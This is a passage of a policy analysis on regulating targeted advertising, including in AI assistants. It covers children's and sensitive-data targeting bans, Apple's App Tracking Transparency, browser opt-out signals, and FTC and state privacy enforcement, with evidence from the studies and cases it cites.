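AI assistants can target ads with unusually little help from other companies. When someone reads about insomnia on an ordinary website, the page may contact a dozen other companies. If she describes her insomnia to an assistant, one company receives a much more detailed account and can sell a mattress ad without passing her words to anyone. Because the operator has no vendors to remove from that process, a new rule on assistants is unlikely to produce a 15% drop in vendor use in its first week. The long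 dispute over Meta's legal basis for personalized ads is a better precedent.

AI assistants need other companies' websites to measure the sales their ads produce. OpenAI's tracking pixel would sit on an advertiser's site, where visitors can refuse it under the European cookie rules. That gives regulators some influence over how well the ads can be measured. But if advertisers behave as websites did when the GDPR took effect in 2018, they will drop smaller vendors first and keep the pixel of the most popular assistant.

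A ban on using old chats for advertising might also cost operators less than they would claim. Laub and colleagues found that most of the value of tracking came from a user ID, which lets advertisers recognize the same person, and that browsing history added little for most publishers. An assistant with user accounts already has such an ID. If chat history is like browsing history, an operator could stop using it for advertising and keep most of its advertising revenue. But chat history may well be worth more, since people tell assistants directly what they need. Operators would also benefit less from the effect that Aridor and colleagues found, because deleting cookies never hid the identity of people who log in to an account.

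Outsiders will find it much harder to measure the effect of a similar rule for AI assistants, because an assistant's operator can search old chats and choose ads on its own servers, where researchers cannot see the process. Researchers could instead create test accounts in Europe and elsewhere, mention insomnia in chats on some accounts but not others, and compare the ads each account gets weeks later. If they began before a rule took effect, they could use difference-in-differences to estimate what it changed.

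## Bans on targeting children, sensitive traits and voters

Some laws ban a kind of targeting outright, unlike the consent rules behind Meta's screens and ordinary cookie banners. To enforce a ban, a regulator doesn't have to judge a consent screen or show that an ad harmed anyone. Such bans now protect children and people with sensitive traits, such as an illness, and partly protect voters.

### Children's videos on YouTube

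In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services directed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect a child's personal data. Since 2013, personal data under COPPA has included cookie identifiers. As Johnson, Lin and colleagues explain in *COPPAcalypse?* (2024), checking parents' consent is rarely worth the cost for a free service, so in practice the rule bans behavioral advertising on children's content.

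YouTube showed behavioral ads on children's channels anyway and described itself as a general-audience site. But according to the FTC, it told the toy company Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11". In September 2019 Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to the FTC and New York State, and to build a system for channel owners to label children's videos. YouTube switched off personalized ads on those videos worldwide in January 2020, four months after the settlement and at least six years after the rule began to cover cookies.

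YouTube could move quickly partly because it didn't have to work out anyone's age. It stopped personalizing ads on videos labeled as made for kids, regardless of who was watching. An adult watching a children's cartoon lost personalized ads too, while a ten-year-old watching a general-audience video could still get them.

Johnson and colleagues measured the effects on popular American channels from July 2018 to December 2020. Using difference-in-differences, they compared 697 channels that had made only children's videos with 3,772 that had made none. The children's channels released 18% fewer videos and got 20% fewer views than they otherwise would have. The smallest quarter of these channels cut output by 24% and the largest quarter by 11%. According to the published version of *COPPAcalypse?*, the share of videos that were original, rather than compilations of old material, fell by 9%.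 Combined with the 18% drop in output, this implies about 25% fewer original videos (0.82 × 0.91 is about 0.75).

The estimate for output is fairly solid, because the researchers got almost the same result when they used children's channels from a year earlier as the comparison group. The estimate for views is weaker, because those data start in October 2019, after the settlement, and the pandemic soon changed how children spent their days.

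These losses are real, but an advertising ban alone might have caused smaller ones. YouTube also removed playlists, subscriber notifications and personalized recommendations from children's videos, which may have gone further than COPPA required, and the researchers could not separate the effects of these changes from those of the advertising ban. One creator told them that ad prices had fallen by 73%. If that was typical, creators cut output surprisingly little. YouTube's promise of $100 million over three years for children's videos, reported in PBS's *How YouTube is tweaking what its kid viewers see*, may have softened the decline.

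The system depends on accurate labels. YouTube checks them with software, but Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner who voted against the settlement, had wanted a "technological backstop" to ensure that behavioral advertising to children stopped (EPIC's *FTC YouTube Settlement Fails to Safeguard Children's Privacy* (2019)). The FTC later alleged that Disney had labeled whole channels instead of individual videos, which left targeted ads on some children's videos. YouTube corrected the labels on more than 300 Disney videos in 2020, according to the National Law Review, but the government did not file its case until September 2025. Disney paid $10 million and must now review its videos individually.

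Even a simple ban can produce a dispute about the facts. *Is there evidence of behaviorally targeted / “personalized” ads*, by the advertising research firm Adalytics, described a campaign set up to avoid people Google had identified as parents. All of the campaign's ads ran on children's channels. Google re-created Adalytics' campaigns and concluded that no personalized ads had run on children's videos (Taylor, 2023, *Our strict privacy standards around made for kids content*). An advertiser's report shows which settings Google's system accepted, but not whether the system used them to choose a viewer. Google's logs could settle the question, but outsiders can't inspect them.

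Advertisers can also reach children without profiling them. Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal (2023), in *Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising*, showed that an advertiser could place ads on specific videos for children. In their sample, 7% of the ads on children's videos were placed this way. Neither COPPA nor the EU's ban forbids this, because it is contextual advertising, but a well-chosen list of videos can reveal a lot about the viewers' age, gender and interests.

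### Minors and sensitive traits in the EU

Article 28(2) of the DSA prohibits platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Article 26(3) prohibits showing users of any age ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. This ban applies even if the user gives explicit consent, which can lift the GDPR's prohibition on using such data.

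*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used automated TikTok accounts in Germany to test the ban on profiling minors. The two accounts in each pair had the same gender and the same interest in beauty, fitness or gaming, but one had a declared age of 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. The accounts liked and saved videos on their topic, then watched TikTok for an hour a day for ten days in December 2025. An AI model classified the 7,095 videos they saw, and its labels for the type of ad matched human judgments about 90% of the time.

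The adult accounts received 515 ads bought through TikTok's advertising system, and the minors' accounts received 28. The minors' ads didn't consistently match their interests, so the researchers concluded that TikTok was complying. That is plausible, but 28 ads are too few to rule out profiling. The minor's account with an interest in gaming received only seven ads, three of them about gaming. The large difference in ad numbers is better evidence that TikTok had changed something for minors.

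Of the 265 ads the minors saw, 237 (89%) were posts in which influencers promoted products or brands promoted themselves, usually without a label. The ban doesn't cover these posts because the DSA counts something as an ad only if someone pays the platform specifically to promote it. The posts also closely matched the minors' interests. For the minor interested in beauty, 92% of them were about beauty, compared with 6% for the other two minors.

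This doesn't show that TikTok singles out hidden ads for targeting, because an account that likes beauty videos will get more of them, and many are promotional. But the girl in this example would get a feed full of beauty promotion chosen from her past behavior, which is much of what the ban was supposed to prevent. Other laws cover part of the gap. EU consumer law prohibits hidden marketing, and the European Commission (2026) points out that EU audiovisual rules restrict video platforms' use of minors' data for targeted advertising. Solarova and colleagues reply that none of these laws specifically requires platforms to detect promotional posts and stop personalizing their delivery to minors.

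The ban on sensitive data produced its clearest change at LinkedIn. Advertisers could target members of particular LinkedIn groups. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, argued in a complaint that a group's name might reveal someone's sexuality, politics or race (EDRi's *Privacy win*). On 14 March 2024, the European Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and by 7 June LinkedIn had announced that it would end the feature. The Commission described this as voluntary and did not find a violation (statement on IEU Monitoring, 2024). The information request changed the practice in 12 weeks, but LinkedIn could still sell ads in many other ways, so giving up this one probably cost it little.

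The case against X has been slower. The European research group AI Forensics used X's public ad repository to find brands that targeted people by politics, health or religion (*When Personal Becomes Profitable*, 2025). TotalEnergies, for example, had excluded people interested in Green politicians. Euronews (2025) reports a similar allegation that McDonald's could exclude users who had engaged with keywords related to antidepressants and suicide. An advertiser might do this to avoid upsetting vulnerable people, but an outright ban applies whatever the motive. Nine groups filed a complaint in July 2025 (EDRi's *Civil society files joint DSA complaint against X*, 2025), and there appears to have been no decision on it by early December 2026.

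People can't notice an ad that an advertiser kept from them, so exclusions are visible only if the platform publishes its targeting terms. According to AI Forensics, X published these terms, while Meta's repository gives only basic demographics. Researchers may therefore find more violations at companies that disclose more. Users can sometimes check for themselves. According to Civitates' *Grantee Spotlight*, the AI Forensics investigation began when the researcher Bouchaud downloaded their own data from X and found an ad aimed at people X had inferred were on the far right.

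A clear rule is of limited use if the regulator prioritizes other cases. The Commission has concentrated its DSA enforcement on risk assessment and transparency, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff notes in *The Commission takes the lead*. Even the Commission's December 2026 findings against Meta over scam ads concern how Meta assessed and reduced risks.

### Political advertising

The EU's political advertising regulation, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Advertisers may use a person's data to target political ads online only if the data came from that person, who explicitly agreed to this use. Even then, they may not use sensitive data for profiling. Political ads must also carry a label that identifies who paid for them.

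Google and Meta instead stopped selling political ads in the EU, citing legal uncertainty and practical difficulties. In France, Twitter had already banned campaign ads after new national rules, and Google had temporarily banned ads on matters of public debate in 2019 (*The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe*, 2025). Later that year, Google limited the targeting of election ads worldwide to age, gender and general location, so it had experience selling political ads with much less targeting when it chose to stop selling them in the EU.

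Leaving the EU political ad market cost Meta little. Parties and candidates spent slightly more than €23 million on Meta ads in the 2024 European elections, excluding France and Portugal, according to *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026). At its 2026 rate of revenue, Meta takes in roughly that much in an hour.

Politicians may have lost more. Those ads appeared over 7 billion times, which works out at about €3.30 per thousand appearances. A new party with few followers and no money for television probably misses cheap ads more than a party whose leader already has a large online audience. In some countries, broadcasters must give parties free airtime, which may replace some of the lost reach. Testing this would require comparing how many people small and large parties reached before and after October 2025.

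It is also unclear how many political ads still get through. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) reports that before Meta withdrew, it identified political ads through advertisers' declarations, automated checks and human review, and sometimes reclassified ads later. An oil company's ad about its climate record is harder to classify than an ad that names a candidate. Advertisers now have a strong reason not to declare such an ad as political, and an undeclared ad lacks the tag that researchers previously searched for.

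If the regulation was meant to stop parties from paying Google and Meta to target voters, the companies' withdrawal from political advertising largely achieved that. But it was also meant to give voters clearly labeled political ads with a known sponsor, and it produced no lawful political ads on these services. Parties can still post for free, and the platforms can still use people's past behavior to decide who sees those posts. Forecasters should therefore count withdrawal separately from compliance.

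### What makes a ban testable

These bans worked best when outsiders could see the prohibited category, a single test could reveal a violation, and the company could switch off one feature to comply.

| Ban | What outsiders can check | What companies switched off | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's videos, US | Labels on videos | Personalized ads on labeled videos | Mislabeled videos and ads placed on chosen children's videos |
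| Profiling of minors, EU | Ads shown to test accounts | Most paid ads to minors, judging by the TikTok test | Promotional posts and minors who give a false age |
| Sensitive data, EU | Targeting terms, if published | LinkedIn's targeting by group | Unpublished terms and inferences |
| Political targeting, EU | Ads that name parties or candidates | All political ads at Google and Meta | Unrecognized issue ads and free posts |

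LinkedIn met all three conditions. Any ad buyer could see the option to target a group, the group's name could be enough to show the problem, and LinkedIn could remove the option without rebuilding its advertising system.

Age is much harder to check than a group's name. The TikTok accounts gave dates of birth that made them minors, so the test couldn't show what happens to a 15-year-old who claims to be 20. The DSA doesn't require platforms to collect extra data to find out who is a minor. In April 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children off Facebook and Instagram, according to The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law*. Any child a platform mistakes for an adult also loses the protection against profiling. Better age checks would help, and the FTC's order lets Disney stop reviewing labels if YouTube can determine the age or age group of all its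 users. But such checks may require more data about everyone.

Targeting based on sensitive traits is hard to detect when a company infers the traits. A keyword such as "antidepressants" is obvious evidence, but an AI system might learn that people who write at 3 a.m. and ask about caffeine buy certain products, without ever recording the word "insomnia". No advertiser would have to choose a sensitive category, so even a detailed ad repository might not show the targeting.

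### A ban for health and political conversations

The EU's existing DSA bans might already partly prohibit AI assistants from using conversations about health or politics for persuasion, but their text refers to "online platforms", and the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. Solarova and colleagues read the ban on profiling minors as covering very large search engines too, but the wording makes that uncertain. Any new EU ban on this kind of persuasion should therefore name assistants explicitly.

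An auditor could compare the ads shown to paired accounts here too. One account would tell the assistant about a month of bad sleep, the other would chat for just as long about gardening, and then both would ask the same question about furnishing a bedroom. To test for political targeting, one account could discuss a Green candidate and the other football before both asked about cars. Running each pair at the same time from the same country would rule out many other explanations for a difference in the ads.

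The number of accounts needed depends on the size of the effect. If 20% of the gardening accounts and 30% of the insomnia accounts got a mattress ad, the auditor would need about 290 accounts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the difference were as large as the one for promotional posts on TikTok, ten of each would be plenty. A regulator could afford either test. The same comparison could also detect that an ad was being excluded from the insomnia accounts, which no individual user could notice.

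The test would miss some uses of related information. An operator could delete everything about the sleepless user's insomnia and still use the fact that she works nights to sell her a mattress. Banning the use of every fact that correlates with a health problem would rule out most personalization, so a law would have to allow some of these uses or ban all advertising based on past chats.

Companies could also dispute whether the rule applies by arguing, as some legal writers do, that using information people volunteer isn't profiling. If that argument succeeded, it would exempt most of what people tell an assistant. Solarova and colleagues reject it because the GDPR defines profiling by what a company does with the data, wherever the data came from.

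The largest gap would be promotion inside the assistant's answers. The DSA's definition of an ad may not cover an assistant's recommendation of its operator's own shop or subscription, because nobody has paid for the recommendation. Comparing paired accounts could reveal that the insomnia account got different recommendations, but that would not prove a violation, because someone who sleeps badly may need a different mattress and an assistant that ignored this would give worse advice.

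The word "persuasion" would make the ban even harder to apply. An assistant that urges a user to see a doctor about her insomnia is using a health conversation to persuade her, and most people would want it to. An exception for advice in the user's interest would require the regulator to judge each conversation, which an outright ban is meant to avoid.

A narrower ban could keep health and political conversations out of the systems that choose ads and rank paid products, without affecting the assistant's memory. Inspectors could run the paired tests and also check those systems' access logs. The operator would still have to identify conversations about health or politics, and an auditor could measure the operator's mistakes with test conversations that mention these subjects only indirectly.

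## Controls built into phones and browsers

Bans and consent rules depend on companies obeying them. A phone or browser can withhold data, so a user's refusal takes effect even if a company wants to ignore it. Apple tried this on a large scale in April 2021 with App Tracking Transparency (ATT).

### How App Tracking Transparency works

Every iPhone has an advertising identifier, a random code that is the same in every app. If a shop's app and a game send the code to an advertising company, the company can tell that both apps are on the same phone and match a purchase in the shop to an ad in the game. Until 2021, apps could read the code unless the phone's owner had found the setting that blocked it.

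Since then, an app that wants the code must show Apple's prompt, which asks permission "to track your activity across other companies' apps and websites". If the user refuses, or the app never asks, the phone gives the app zeros in place of the code. Kraft, Skiera and Koschella explain in *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (2023) that apps could not show the prompt to minors, to people who had switched off all such requests, or to anyone who had already refused. Apps could choose only when to ask and how to describe their purpose.

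The rest depends on Apple's policies. An app can still read a separate code that links apps from the same publisher, as well as details such as the phone's model and language. Apple forbids fingerprinting, which means combining such details to recognize a phone, but companies can do it on their own servers, where Apple can't see it. Apple defines tracking as giving an app's data to data brokers or linking it with data from other companies, so a company may use whatever its own apps collect.

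If a user refuses tracking in an AI assistant's app, the operator can't read her phone's advertising identifier. But it can still use her chats to choose ads in the assistant and, as Meta does, in its other apps.

Each website designs its own cookie banner and relies on its own code to carry out the user's choice. Apple wrote the same tracking prompt for all apps, and its software enforces a refusal. Apps still found ways to influence the answer. Some first show their own screen to persuade people to agree, and *A Big Step Forward?* (2025) cites a study in which 59% of apps used manipulative design around the prompt.

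### How many people agree

The measurement company Adjust found that 16% of users agreed to tracking in May 2021 and 25% about a year later, according to the IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. The rate reached 38% in early 2026, according to Adjust's *Mobile App Use Grew Globally In 2025 With Continued Move To Multi-Platform* (2026). Another measurement company, AppsFlyer, reports higher rates for 2025 of 47% in Germany and just under 51% in France, according to IT Brief UK. Both companies sell services to advertisers, and their customers' apps may not be typical. The rise might mean that people mind tracking less, or that developers have learned when to ask.

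These rates also overstate the share of users apps can track because they count only users who saw the prompt, as Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* explains for its own figures. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of users are adults, 80% of those adults allow apps to ask, apps ask 70% of that group, and 35% of the people asked agree. Apps can then track 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.35, or about 18%, of all users.

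That matches US data on billions of ad views, in which Kraft and colleagues found that the trackable share of advertising on Apple devices fell from 73% to 18%. No study of the GDPR found such a large change in tracking.

### What it cost advertisers and Meta

Kraft and colleagues also found that advertisers paid 51% more to reach a trackable user than an untrackable one. If an ad shown to an untrackable user costs $1.00, the average price falls from about $1.37 to $1.09 when the share of trackable users drops from 73% to 18%. That is a loss of about a fifth for the apps that sell the ad space, close to the paper's estimate of 21%. This calculation assumes the price gap stays the same.

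After ATT, advertisers lost information about which ads led to sales. *Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of Meta campaign run by the same advertisers. One kind sought purchases on the advertiser's own site, which Meta could no longer observe as well, and the other sought clicks on Meta's services, which it could still count. The share of people who clicked fell by 37% in the purchase campaigns relative to the click campaigns after ATT.

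Aridor and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare online shops that had relied heavily on Meta with shops that had not. In a 2024 draft, they estimated that revenue at the heavily reliant shops fell 39% relative to the others, with the loss concentrated among small shops. In a separate sample of 222 shops, those that relied more on Meta lost about 29% of their orders from new customers, while orders from repeat customers did not fall significantly.

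The 2025 version gives a range of 8% to 40% for the loss of revenue, and the lower end is easier to believe. In the year before ATT, the average shop in the main sample made about 25% of its revenue from Apple mobile devices, so even losing all of those sales would not have reduced its revenue by 39%. Small online shops had also boomed during the pandemic and may have declined as physical shops reopened, regardless of ATT. And if some customers moved to shops that relied less on Meta, the comparison counts each of those sales twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other.

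In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Meta's advertising revenue fell slightly, from $114.9 billion in 2021 to $113.6 billion in 2022, a year when it also faced a weak advertising market and competition from TikTok. If Wehner was right, Apple's changes reduced Meta's 2022 advertising revenue by about 8%.

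Meta's advertising revenue then recovered, rising to $131.9 billion in 2023 and $160.6 billion in 2024, and was still growing by 27% a year in mid-2026. Meta had used statistics to estimate many of the purchases it could no longer see, and had improved the AI models that choose ads based on activity on its own services. The recovery suggests that a company with enough data of its own can adapt to losing other companies' data within about two years, although Meta's revenue might have grown even more without ATT.

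### The tracking that continued

Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022) tested Apple's control in *Goodbye Tracking?*. They downloaded two versions of 1,759 apps from the UK App Store, one from before the new rules and one from after, and recorded what each sent during its first 30 seconds on an iPhone. Of the older versions, 26% sent the advertising identifier. None of the newer versions did when the phone's owner had refused tracking.

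Most other measures barely changed. The average app contained 3.7 tracking libraries before and 3.6 after, and the number of tracking domains it contacted at startup rose from 4.0 to 4.7. More apps also sent out the phone's model and software version, which can help with fingerprinting.

Nine apps obtained a shared identifier that Umeng, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, computed on its servers from details of the phone. The researchers reported this to Apple in November 2021. Three months later, some apps were still fetching the identifier, and others had encrypted the exchange so that outsiders could no longer read it. More apps may have been tracking users this way, because the researchers could find only identifiers that were sent back to the phone and would have missed a company that matched users entirely on its own servers.

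Apple requires each app to carry a label describing the data it collects, but relies on developers' statements instead of software for this information. In the same study, 80% of the apps labeled as collecting no data contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a tracking company's server as soon as they started.

### The competition cases against Apple

Apple also sells advertising. It chooses its ads using data from its own services, which it does not define as tracking, so it does not have to show the ATT prompt. It asks for consent to personalized ads on a separate screen.

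France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, finding that the company's App Tracking Transparency system was needlessly complicated and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. Italy fined Apple €98.6 million that December because developers had to ask users for consent twice, once under privacy law and once under Apple's rules.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, began its case in 2022. According to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), the authority objected that the prompt for other companies' apps had a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", while Apple's own screen referred to "personalized advertising". Its preliminary view was that the wording, layout and order of the buttons steered people toward refusing other companies and accepting Apple.

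*UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's reply that it is "bound by the exact same requirements as all developers". That may be true, but Apple wrote the requirements, and they don't cover the way it advertises. The difference in wording between the two screens is harder to defend, because Apple could have used similar wording on both without weakening anyone's privacy.

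The complainants also suspected that Apple had a financial motive. Apple often takes a commission when people pay for apps but generally gets no share of the apps' advertising revenue, so it would gain if developers switched from advertising to charging users. PPC Land reports that a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler found almost no switch to charging. The chance that an app charged an upfront price rose by only 0.071 percentage points relative to apps on Google's store.

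The German case ended in August 2026 with binding commitments, no fine and no formal finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple must remove the hand and the word "tracking", make the two screens more alike, and let publishers write up to 4,000 characters about why they want the data. The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them. ZAW (2026), a German advertising association, sees a substantial basis for damages claims, though the lack of a formal finding will make them harder to win.

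Apple plans to introduce a new App Tracking Transparency prompt with iOS 27.2. Belfiore (2026), in *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps*, reports that it will be mandatory in five EU countries, but Mendes (2026), in *iOS 27.2 lets developers use an alternative App Tracking Transparency prompt*, describes it as optional for developers in the EU. Apple's German deadline is around mid-December 2026. In Britain, Apple faces a £2 billion lawsuit brought on behalf of app developers.

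The Bundeskartellamt says its aim is to let people choose freely, not to raise consent rates. But Rijo (2026) notes in *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* that apps will be able to ask again a year after a refusal. Publishers will have more room and more chances to persuade people, so the prompt will come to resemble a cookie banner, although software will still enforce a refusal.

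### A signal that websites must obey

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser setting that adds a short message to every request for a web page, telling the site not to sell or share the visitor's data. It doesn't block any data itself, so it works only if the site complies. An older signal called Do Not Track worked similarly, and most companies ignored it because no law required them to obey. California and about ten other states, including Colorado and Connecticut, treat GPC as a binding opt-out.

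*Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) examined how websites responded as California's amended privacy law took effect. Sites can publish a small file to state that they respect the opt-out signal. The number of sites in the study's sample that did so rose from 18 in November 2022 to 56 in July 2023, when enforcement was due to begin, and then stayed flat for five months. By November 2023, 1,350 sites had language related to such opt-outs in their privacy policies.

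Companies apparently prepared for the deadline and then stopped, much as websites did with the GDPR. A court had postponed enforcement of some of the new rules just before they were due to take effect, which may explain part of the plateau. The files and policies also show only what companies say they do. Testing compliance would mean sending the signal and checking whether the site still passed data to advertisers.

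Other evidence suggests that many sites do not comply. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Feamster and colleagues, 2024) found a significant number of sites that were subject to the law but offered no way to opt out. California settled with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, partly over ignored signals. Three years later, California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation into the same problem, one of several enforcement efforts listed in *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025). There is little evidence so far that enforcement against a few companies raised compliance among the rest.

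Few people send the signal unless their browser makes it easy. From January 2027, a California law, AB 566, will require browsers to include a setting that sends it. The law does not cover phone operating systems, which the governor cited as a concern when he vetoed a broader bill in 2024. People who use an assistant through its app will therefore gain little from the law.

The European Commission proposed a similar system in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Websites would have to accept consent and refusals sent automatically by software, and larger browser makers would have to provide the setting. Media companies would be exempt, although news sites use the most trackers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text before it becomes law. Websites would then have two years from the date it takes effect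 to comply, and browser makers would have four. If it took effect in mid-2027, browser makers would have until mid-2031 to provide the setting.

The European signal could restrict assistants more than California's signal, GPC, does. An operator that uses people's chats with its assistant to choose ads is not selling the chats or sharing them with another company, so GPC does not stop it. GPC would mainly stop an advertiser from sending purchase data back to the operator. The European signal, as the Commission has drafted it, also covers refusals of consent and objections to direct marketing, which could apply to a company's use of its own records.

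### What an assistant's user could control

Apple could block the advertising identifier because apps had to get it from the phone. An assistant's operator usually has the chat history on its own servers and needs it to answer questions, which limits the controls any device can enforce.

| Control | What the user's device can enforce | What depends on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Setting that keeps memory out of advertising | Nothing | Obeying the setting |
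| Signal from the phone or browser | Sending the same refusal every time | Obeying the signal |
| Separate storage on the operator's servers | Nothing | Keeping the advertising system away from the memory |
| Memory stored on the phone | Releasing only what a question requires | Not keeping what it receives or using it for ads |
| Servers whose software the phone can check | Refusing to send data to unapproved software | Designing software that doesn't leak |

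A setting inside the assistant is the easiest control to build, but outsiders can't see whether it works. They also couldn't see whether the assistant obeyed a signal from the operating system. That signal would, however, let the user refuse personalized persuasion once, outside the chat and in wording the assistant's operator did not choose. It would also give a regulator a clear record of what the user had asked for.

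Separate storage would make accidental violations less likely. If the assistant's memory and the advertising system used different databases and encryption keys, an engineer would have to connect them deliberately, and access logs could show it. The operator would control both keys, so it could still connect the two systems, but inspectors could check whether it had.

Storing an assistant's memory on the user's phone would give her control over most of it. If she asked about mattresses, the phone might share that she works nights but not that she had insomnia for a month. Unless the model ran entirely on the phone, the operator would still learn that she works nights and could keep a record of it.

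For a model that runs on remote servers, the strongest option is to let the phone verify the servers' software before sending any data. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute, devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has published for inspection. An assistant's operator could use a similar design to process memories in a sealed system that cannot pass them to advertising. This comes closest to ATT's technical enforcement, but the operator would have to adopt it voluntarily or be required to by law. The operator would also have to keep its advertising system separate from answers that draw on memory.

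Apple and Google make both phone software and assistants, so a signal under their control could start the same dispute as Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT). Each would have a reason to discourage people from sharing data with a competitor's assistant and encourage them to share it with its own. A law could avoid much of this by setting the wording and requiring the phone makers' own assistants to obey the same signal.

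## American enforcement: federal orders, state cases and private lawsuits

A user who turns off personalized ads in an assistant usually has to trust the company to obey the setting. If the company ignores it, that can count as a broken promise under American law, and most federal privacy cases are based on broken promises.

### How an FTC case works

The FTC can challenge deceptive or unfair practices under Section 5. A practice is deceptive if a company's claim, or its silence about something important, is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Deception is usually easier to prove, because the FTC can compare what a company promised with what it did.

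Most companies settle without admitting wrongdoing and accept a consent order, which can last 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's quickest way of winning refunds.

The FTC can seek penalties for a first offense when a company breaks a more specific rule, such as the children's privacy rule behind YouTube's $170 million settlement. A general rule on commercial surveillance could have extended first-offense penalties to behavioral advertising. The FTC asked for public comments on such a rule in August 2022 but had not proposed any text when its leadership changed in January 2025, and it does not appear to have proposed any since.

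### Facebook under two orders

In its first Facebook case, the FTC alleged that the company had told people they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it. The resulting 2012 order carried no fine, but it required Facebook to get consent before sharing data more widely than users' settings allowed and to hire outside assessors every two years.

The order did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm targeted ads using data that a personality quiz had collected from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles. The FTC began investigating in March 2018. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, less than four weeks of its revenue that year, to settle FTC charges that it had violated the 2012 order. A court approved the settlement in April 2020, and Facebook paid that year.

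Facebook also agreed to stop targeting ads with phone numbers that people had provided for account security, a practice the FTC had challenged in its complaint. According to the law firm Hunton, Facebook also needed consent for new uses of facial recognition and had to encrypt passwords. But NDTV reported that the company could keep collecting the same data and mostly keep targeting ads in the same way. BloombergQuint's *Facebook’s FTC Deal* noted that many of the terms covered things the company already did or had promised to do. Facebook's advertising revenue roughly doubled between 2018 and 2021.

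The settlement order mainly changed how Facebook makes decisions, for example by requiring a privacy review of every new or modified product. The order was in force in December 2025, when Meta began using conversations with its AI to choose ads. A review might have influenced details such as which topics Meta excludes, but the order didn't prohibit the practice.

In May 2023 the FTC proposed a much stricter order that would bar Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. The FTC relied on its power to reopen orders when conditions change or the public interest requires it. Even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted to start the process, questioned whether the ban was closely enough related to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. The FTC has ruled that it can reopen the order, and Meta (2024) filed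 a 179-page response opposing the change. The FTC appears not to have made a final decision by early December 2026, 43 months after the proposal. Evidently, the FTC can't quickly add restrictions to an existing order if the company objects.

### Health data and deletion

The FTC has gone further in cases about health data. GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, gave Facebook lists of people who had bought particular medicines, to show them health ads. The online therapy company BetterHelp gave Facebook its customers' email addresses so that Facebook could find similar people to advertise to. Both companies had promised to keep health information private.

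In 2023 GoodRx agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for breaking a rule on reporting health data breaches, and BetterHelp agreed to refund $7.8 million to about 800,000 people, or roughly $10 each. More importantly, both orders banned the companies from sharing health data for advertising, even though the original offense was a broken promise. Neither company can avoid the ban by rewriting its privacy policy.

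These two bans are probably the closest American precedents for an assistant that learns about a user's insomnia, but both concern sharing data with other companies. An assistant's operator that sells its own ads could use the information without sharing it, so the FTC would need a differently worded ban.

Other companies had reason to take notice, but the problem may have continued. In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued the telehealth company Hims & Hers, alleging that it had shared patients' health data with Meta and Snap (Levine, 2026, *Hims & Hers Sued Over Sharing Health Data With Meta, Snap*). The company denies the allegations.

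GoodRx and BetterHelp also had to tell the companies that received the data to delete it. Deleting data doesn't remove what an advertising model has learned from it, so the FTC has sometimes ordered companies to delete models too. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a small photo app, to delete facial recognition models trained on users' photos. The FTC could use this remedy on a model that ranks an assistant's ads, since the operator could train a new one without the chats it wasn't allowed to use. Deleting the assistant's main language model would be far more expensive, and a court would presumably want strong evidence that the chats had shaped it.

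Private plaintiffs have also gotten companies to delete data. Google settled a class action over Chrome's Incognito mode by deleting data and changing internal policies, but it paid users nothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*.

### State cases and private lawsuits

State attorneys general and private plaintiffs have won much larger sums than the FTC usually does. The durations in the table run from the start of the lawsuit, or of the investigation in the FTC's case, to the settlement or verdict. For the Illinois case, the end date is the court's approval of the settlement.

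| Case | Start and outcome | Months | Amount | Paid? | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC and Facebook, broken order | March 2018 to July 2019 | 16 | $5 billion | Yes, in 2020 | New reviews, similar ad targeting |
| Texas and Meta, facial recognition | February 2022 to July 2024 | 29 | $1.4 billion | In installments over five years | Meta had already shut the system |
| Texas and Google, location, Incognito and biometrics | January 2022 to May 2025 | 39 | $1.375 billion | Due under the settlement | None required, according to Google |
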